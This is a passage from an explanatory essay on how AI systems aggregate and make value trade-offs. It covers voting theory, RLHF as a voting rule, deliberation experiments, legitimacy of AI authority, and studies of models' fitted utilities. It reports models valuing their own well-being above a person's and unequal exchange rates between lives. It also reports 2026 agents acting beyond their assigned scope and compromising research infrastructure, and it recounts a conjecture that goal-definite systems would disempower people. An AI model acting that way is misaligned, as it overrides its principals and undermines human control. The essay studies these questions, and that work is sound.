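| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
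| 2 | C | B | A |

An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. A method called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's win over B, so B wins. A computer can do all three counts instantly, but the ballots don't determine which count to use.

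### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules can use only rankings. More information about how strongly people feel removes that restriction. Suppose the councillors rate each project from 0 to 10:

| | Wall | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Total if Carla counts twice | 20 | 19 | 22 |

Adding up the ratings makes the school the winner and removes the cycle. If the ratings are comparable between people, addition meets versions of all four conditions without a dictator. For this reason, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's result may not constrain AI systems. But precise ratings don't help if nobody can tell whether Anna's 10 means as much as Carla's. People who know a computer will add up their ratings also have a reason to exaggerate.

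If we know more about the options, we can sometimes relax a different condition, that the rule must work for every possible set of rankings. For example, if the council is choosing only the height of the wall, and everyone prefers heights closer to their own favourite, majority votes never form a cycle.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for addition. He assumed that each person has consistent preferences about risky choices, of the kind that expected utility describes, and that society's preferences are consistent in the same way. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

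W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ.

The theorem does not determine the weights a₁ to aₙ. If Carla is seriously ill and the clinic matters more to her than any project matters to the others, the council might count her ratings twice, and then the clinic wins. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is also a choice, because each person's scale is arbitrary. Doubling all of Carla's ratings and halving her weight would not change the result.

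Harsanyi's assumptions are also open to dispute. Suppose two patients have an equal need for the same kidney. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether a hospital tosses a coin or just picks one of them, but most people think the coin toss is fairer. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. A trusted AI forecaster could help people agree on probabilities, but not on the weights.

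### Populations of different sizes

Climate and family policies affect how many people will ever live, so a government may have to compare populations of different sizes. Ranking these populations by total welfare implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Taking the average avoids that result but leads to a worse one. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding 1,000 people at 90 would lower the average to 95, while adding one tortured person at −100 would lower it only to 99.8. By this measure, adding the tortured person is therefore better.

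The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems that rule out any ranking without some such flaw. Eckersley presents the simplest, which can be illustrated by starting with a million people at 100 and changing the population in three steps:

1. Raise the million to 101 and add a much larger group at 1, whose lives are just worth living. This should not make things worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
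2. Bring everyone to 2. If the added group is large enough, the gain in equality should make this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3, which is better for all of them.

A vast population at 3 is therefore better than the original million at 100. But many people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large. If the original million are such a population, the four judgments contradict each other.

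Some philosophers reject one of the judgments and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful AI system while people disagree so much, and recommends making the system uncertain about its objective. The contradiction sets a minimum for that uncertainty. Since the four judgments can't all be right, the probabilities that each is wrong must add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them must be 25% or more.

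Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful system with a definite, open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower people who could get in its way, whereas one that was uncertain about its objective would usually tolerate them. The kind of uncertainty matters, because a system that weighted each possible objective by its probability and maximised the total would again have a single definite objective. Wang's proposal avoids this by leaving some comparisons open, but Eckersley finds no ideal way for a system to act when it can't rank its options.

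Like the fairness results, these theorems apply to people as well as machines, because they cover any method of turning preferences or welfare into a ranking. Members of a committee can change their minds through discussion, but software can take part in that discussion too. The theorems count against the hope that enough information about what people want would determine a single goal. Proposals such as extrapolated volition partly depend on that hope.

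### The voting rule inside AI training

Developers who train a chatbot on many people's judgments are using a voting rule, whether or not they mean to. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) so that

probability that a rater prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

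They then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. If the raters basically agree but sometimes make mistakes, the scores estimate their shared opinion. If they disagree, the same calculation combines their opinions. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this calculation ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

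The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Adding a near-copy of one answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B, so A wins by three points to two. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B itself. B now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce paraphrases constantly, so this could easily happen in training.

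A real reward model can do even worse, because it has to score every answer with the same set of adjustable numbers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Cycles are another problem, because no set of scores can represent them. If three people rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is only about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chance approaches certainty as the number of possible answers grows. The proof assumes that rankings are partly random, and real opinions may be more orderly. A cycle also does little harm if it involves only bad answers.

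One way to handle a cycle is to choose at random, with probabilities that no rival option or mixture of options can beat on average. In the 23-voter example, this gives A a 27% chance, B 64% and C 9%. A chatbot that answers the same political question many times could vary its answers in this way, but a country can't do so with a decision it makes only once, such as building a dam.

Asking each rater for more than one comparison also helps. With only one, developers can't distinguish a population that barely cares from one split into halves with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions about people's preferences. Developers could then favour an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, so a developer who prefers the first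 answer is making a judgment about equality.

### A rule that players voted for

An AI system can look for a compromise without anyone telling it how to weigh equality against reward for effort. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using an investment game that groups of four people played for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received ten coins, and the other three each received the same number, from two to ten. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. A rule then divided the fund among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin from it, so people are tempted to let others pay.

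The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. An AI system then tested rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won the most votes. The resulting rule paid people largely according to the fraction of their own coins they had put in, which helped poorer players. It paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

New players then tried this rule and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again:

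| Rival to the AI system's rule | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% |
| Payment by the fraction of one's coins put in | 54.5% |
| Human referees, trained and paid to win votes | 63.3% |

The closest rival did about as well as the AI system's rule when starting wealth was most unequal. Another version of the system was trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and 57.2% of players preferred the original to it. This version paid the richest player so little that they stopped contributing, which left everyone poorer.

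The experiment is good evidence that a machine can find a popular balance between conflicting values, at least in a small game. But the researchers had already set the machine's objective, which was to win a majority of votes. They also decided who could vote and how many coins each player started with. Players could vote only on how to divide the fund, even if they thought it unfair that one person received ten coins and the others two. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority exploit a minority, and say that their results don't support "AI government".

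In a follow-up game about a shared resource, Hauser, Tuyls and colleagues trained an AI system to maximise the players' total return (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2024). It learned to temporarily give less to players who didn't give back. The researchers then used what it had learned to write a simpler, explainable rule, which performed about as well and was more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) found that rules that adapt to scarcity did better than fixed ones in networks of shared resources, though this was in simulations.

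### The Habermas Machine

People can also change their views when they hear one another's reasons. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

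Each person in a group of about five privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting method that near-identical statements can't distort, and showed the group the leading statements. The participants ranked these themselves and criticised the winner, and the system then revised it.

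The researchers compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators in 75 groups, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, though participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of people for and against a proposal grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

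The researchers also held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. People may also endorse a statement as a fair summary of a dispute, which is a weaker form of agreement than agreeing on a policy.

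The researchers had made several choices in advance, as in the investment game. They vetted the questions, made endorsement the objective and gave everyone's predicted ranking equal weight. In an earlier version of the system, they had compared adding up everyone's preferences with considering only the most dissatisfied person. Choosing between these rules was a value judgment, as with the clinic for two villages.

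*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews the main criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas didn't think the purpose of deliberation was consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may undermine what he valued. Another worry is that technical fixes take the politics out of political disputes. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critique in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate.

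### Larger groups and newer tests

The machine's developers have since considered how to use it with many more people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within each group of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. Nobody has shown that this works at that scale, and the result might depend on who sits where. For example, if nine people sit at three tables and each table casts one vote for its majority's choice, four people can win by holding two of the three seats at two tables.

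The developers also warn that the system may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English. Those people would in effect have a weaker vote. One remedy is to show participants the predictions and let them correct mistakes.

People need time to read and reply, however quickly the machine works. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let many more people take part. But participants in the earlier experiment changed their minds, and people who never see the discussion might not. The representatives could then reach an agreement that the people themselves don't share.

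Another approach helps people accept decisions they oppose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) used a randomised experiment with 181 people to test a display that combined predicted support for policies with personal experiences collected by an AI interviewer. Every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display considered them more legitimate. The AI system only helped to explain the decisions, so this is weak evidence that people would accept an AI system making them.

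### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) implies that finding the best possible goal for a country would not entitle an AI system to rule it. Estlund grants for the sake of argument that political questions have correct answers and that some people know them better than others. But he thinks it is a mistake, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, to conclude that this knowledge gives them authority over others.

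Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. An AI system's forecasting record would not resolve this disagreement, because people who disagree about religion or equality would also disagree about how to score its values. Competence still matters to Estlund, who holds that democracy's authority depends partly on its making decisions that are better than chance.

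Joseph Raz's view of authority is more favourable to machines. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A system whose directives were reliably better than people's own decisions might pass this test. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and a society's goals may be among them.

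The philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's concerns to software in a 2016 paper on "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He thought a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. As algorithms become more complex, people may be unable to follow or challenge how they reach decisions, even if the results are good. He doubted that people could easily resist such systems or keep up with them.

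Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind and a co-author of the 2026 paper on AI mediation, argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles, not the true moral theory. People with different beliefs could endorse such principles because they already agree on them, as many do on basic human rights, or because they would choose them if they didn't know their own position in society. They could also vote on the principles. People disagree about which procedures are fair too, as the 23-voter example suggests, but a group can use a procedure without everyone agreeing that it is perfect. Many people accept election results under voting rules they would like to change, provided they can campaign to change them.

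### Delegating values and taking them back

Democracies already let unelected officials decide questions of value. Judges weigh privacy against security. US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Voters don't approve each decision, and many couldn't follow the economics. They accept the arrangement partly because elected politicians created it and can change it.

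A parliament could authorise an AI system in the same way. It might let the system set the balance between flood protection and farming within stated limits, require it to publish its reasons, and give farmers the right to appeal to a person. The authority could expire after two years unless parliament renewed it. If courts and central banks are legitimate, it seems this arrangement could be too, unless legitimacy requires a human to make the final decision.

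Tessler and colleagues describe how a public process produced the American formula for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others objected that the old system treated some groups unfairly. After many rounds of consultation, they helped produce a new formula that weighs ten variables. A computer can apply the formula to each patient, but the formula's authority comes partly from the people who helped write it. The process took 20 years, and AI mediation might make similar processes faster.

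Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* that legislatures should delegate to independent agencies only when they can state a clear goal that society has settled on, and should keep major choices about who gains and who loses. By that standard, a parliament could ask an AI system to meet an inflation target but not to decide how equal the country should be. Governments don't always follow such advice. The US Congress, for example, gave the Federal Reserve two goals that can conflict, maximum employment and stable prices.

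Taking authority back from an AI system could also be harder than taking it back from a central bank. After twenty years of relying on the system, few officials might still know how to do its work. People would have to notice that its decisions had become bad, which could be hard if they depended on the system for information. Parliament can revoke the system's legal authority in a day, but this achieves little if nobody can switch the system off or replace it.

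### Would people accept it?

Surveys suggest that people are more comfortable with AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers in public administration. They objected less when AI supported officials, but consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone.

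*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research showing that people also view AI more favourably for some decisions, such as helping unemployed people into work or settling refugees, than for others, such as deciding parole. It also cites a German study of 71 uses of AI, in which perceived benefits and risks explained most of the differences in how people valued those uses, with benefits counting for more. If this finding holds, opposition could weaken as the systems improve.

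Some people also resist AI that only helps them deliberate, a reaction that *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) calls an "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that certain groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups stayed away, even a system that treated every participant equally would misrepresent what the public wanted.

Most of these findings concern tasks within goals that a government has already set, so they are weak evidence of how people would react if an AI system chose the goals. Acceptance also doesn't settle whether a system has the right to decide. People might accept a system because it is convenient or reject it because it is unfamiliar, whether or not it is fair.

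## Do AI systems already set goals and make trade-offs?

AI systems already make trade-offs, because a system that has to choose between two outcomes will favour one even if nobody told it how to weigh them. Language models rank very different outcomes fairly consistently, but the rate at which they would trade one good for another can nearly double when the same question appears in a different kind of document. AI systems set goals only in the limited sense that they work out steps towards goals people give them, and people still set the research priorities at the leading AI companies.

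### How a model comes to favour some outcomes

If a council asks a chatbot how to cut £1 million from its budget, the chatbot will suggest some cuts and not others. It might prioritise road repairs over libraries, although nobody at the company that built it considered that choice.

This ranking comes from training. Developers first adjust a language model's numbers until it predicts the next word well across a large amount of text. To predict how an editorial will continue, the model has to learn which outcomes the writer would welcome. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. The model uses the same numbers to answer every question, including questions no rater saw.

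It is unclear which stage matters more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the later stage mostly changes a model's style and leaves the values it absorbed from the original text largely intact. That text comes from many kinds of writers who disagree, so a model's apparent values might depend on the kind of text it is producing.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

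Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the preferences of 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would pick one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

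They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these probabilities. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 69% of the time.

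Finally, they checked the function's predictions against the model's choices, and found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

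A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the pairs are easy. A model that had learned only that saving lives matters more than getting a kayak would answer them consistently.

The larger models' utilities also resembled each other more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers train on much of the same text. But companies also use similar methods in the later stages of training, so the resemblance doesn't show which stage is responsible.

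### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed result concerns exchange rates between lives. The researchers varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, then one life in that country has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing people of one country more than another.

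The formula can give an extreme rate even when the model's preference is mild. If a is only 0.25, utility rises slowly with the number of lives, and a gap of 0.58 in b gives a rate of ten to one. With the variances in the earlier example, the model would choose to save one person in the favoured country over one person in the other about 72% of the time. That would still be a troubling bias, but few people would describe it as valuing one life as much as ten.

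Forcing a model to choose may also create differences that would not otherwise appear. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. This is a strong objection to calling the exchange rates the model's values, but a weaker one to using them to predict what a model would do, because a system that allocates scarce medicine can't always answer that it is indifferent. A model may also have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such questions.

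Developers can change these trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including on questions outside its training. They built the assembly by giving a language model profiles from US census data, and made each simulated citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, leaving out independents. The retrained model's values therefore depended on whom the researchers chose to include.

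### The same question in a different document

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on superficial details. The rankings barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long stretches of computer code.

Trhlik and colleagues tested a more realistic change. They asked five models to choose between outcomes, both as a standalone question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rankings were least stable for human lives, animals and the model's own preservation.

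The exchange rates varied more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The most extreme shifts are probably not very informative, because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Comparisons with large sums of money are less prone to this problem, but the rate between money and human life still varied by a factor of 1.89.

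That is enough to change a decision. At the reservoir, the right action depended on whether a flooded town was more or less than five times as bad as a ruined harvest. A model that treated the flood as 4 times as bad in a news article but 7.5 times as bad in a school essay would recommend opposite actions in the two contexts, given the same forecasts.

For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

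Someone who believes models have stable values could reply that the model was only predicting what a typical essay would conclude, as a speechwriter can write for either party. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this explanation from a change in the model's own preferences. The difference may not matter to someone who uses the essay, but it matters a great deal to anyone who tests a model in one setting and then relies on it in another.

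### Better versions that do worse

Someone who prefers a holiday in Lisbon to a new television should also prefer a better holiday in Lisbon to that television. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested language models for this kind of consistency. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They then asked the models to choose between each of the seven versions, including the original, and 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each question 20 times. A consistent model should choose a better version over the same unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse version.

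This held in only about 60% of cases, averaged over 16 models and settings. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80% when it reasoned before answering. Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 59%, whereas the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74%. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models tested both with and without it, including all three GPT-5.4 models, and lowered the score of the sixth, GLM-4.5.

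The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. A curve that never changed direction fitted the results well on average, so the models usually followed a trend, though imperfectly. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training text. Some of these outcomes may also be incommensurable. If so, a model could reasonably pick either one, and an uneven pattern would not be a mistake. But the models usually gave nearly the same answer all 20 times, and arbitrary picks would probably vary more.

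### Do these preferences affect anything else?

A model might choose one outcome over another in a questionnaire without doing anything to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utility functions to the models' choices, and these predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing these promises.

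When the prize was an outcome the models ranked highly, their entries beat entries written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. If the models were trying to achieve what they preferred, they should have written better for the outcomes they ranked highly.

The models could have written better, since their entries won 77% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to do well. They wrote worse when the promised prize was plainly harmful, so the promises had some effect.

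This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a list of a model's goals. But Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and which requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The preferences therefore seem to matter most when someone asks a model to choose or advise, which is what a government would ask it to do.

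### Are the models' moral judgments any good?

People often rate models' moral advice highly. In a 2025 study, the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

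A high rating shows that readers find the advice convincing, but the advice could still be wrong, and readers may be responding partly to clear or sympathetic prose. The rating also doesn't show that the model would give consistent advice in related cases, where the ladder test found problems.

In 2025, Daniel Kilov and colleagues gave six leading models a harder test. They compared the models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on how well they noticed morally relevant facts, weighed them sensibly and recognised when they needed more information. The models generally did better than ordinary people on standard examples, where the relevant facts are easy to spot. Several models did significantly worse on new examples that hid those facts among irrelevant details.

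Newer models may have closed this gap. But the result shows that a good score can depend on someone having already picked out what matters. When a government is choosing its goals, its problems don't come with that work already done.

Models also make value judgments in tasks that nobody presents as moral, where few users would think to check for them. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six models with people on tasks such as deciding how much to tip in a restaurant. Even when the prompt specified the United States, every model tipped well below the usual 20%. On multiple-choice tasks, reordering the options changed the models' choices substantially, but no order made them match people's. Some of the models were already old, and matching people is not always desirable.

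### Who chooses the question in AI research?

Research is a good place to look for goal-setting because someone has to decide what to study. In September 2026, two leading AI companies published figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

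The company also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. The agents often needed help with the rest of the work too, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rated its work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels, which differ in how much a person directs the work:

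| Level | What the AI system does | Who chooses the problem | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From nothing at AL0 to less than at AL3 | A person | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close direction | A person | 64–74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | A person | 26% |
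| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | The AI system | None |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, so it has grown very fast. But "leads" is misleading, because a lead researcher usually helps choose the question, and at AL4 a person supplies it.

It can be hard to separate choosing a question from answering it. A system prompted to make a program run 10% faster has little say over the goal, but one prompted to make a chatbot more honest has to work out what honesty requires, such as whether the chatbot should volunteer bad news. As prompts become more general, a system could settle more and more questions of value without ever reaching AL5.

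Public tests rarely measure how well a model chooses questions either. In CORE-Bench, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The model doesn't have to decide whether the paper's question was worth asking, because somebody else already has.

Both companies reported their own figures. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded.

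Outsiders have found problems with such evidence before. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It thought the company's survey of how people used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It is plausible that people still choose the questions, but nobody outside these companies can easily check this.

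### Four meanings of "setting a goal"

People who disagree about whether AI sets goals often mean different things by "setting goals". The phrase can mean working out subgoals, proposing goals to people, acting on a goal that nobody assigned, or choosing a goal and having others accept the choice as justified.

AI systems routinely work out subgoals. An agent repairing a program may decide to reproduce the fault, find its cause and then test a solution. Mazeika and colleagues found signs that models also value some situations as means to an end. They described situations that could lead to good or bad results with different probabilities, and the larger models ranked the situations roughly as if they mattered only for their likely results. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

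Proposing goals is also easy to observe, since a chatbot will list research questions or priorities for a city when asked. These proposals have no effect unless a person adopts them, and their influence is hard to measure from the amount of text. One sentence suggesting a new line of research could occupy a laboratory for a year but would add almost nothing to OpenAI's count of its agents' output.

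There is some evidence of AI systems acting on goals that nobody assigned. In 2026 AI agents acted outside their assigned scope, in some cases compromising OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They pursued subgoals nobody had authorised, but they may not have had a new final goal, because an agent can break rules while pursuing the task it was given. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that behaviour alone can't settle whether they did, although it would help to change the assigned task and see whether the behaviour continued.

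Accepting an AI system's choice of goal as justified would go much further than any of this. The people who rated GPT-4o's ethical advice highly did not have to live by it. The players in Koster's investment game voted for an AI system's rule that applied to them, but it only divided money in a game the researchers had designed. Nobody appears to have shown that a community accepted a final goal because an AI system had chosen it.
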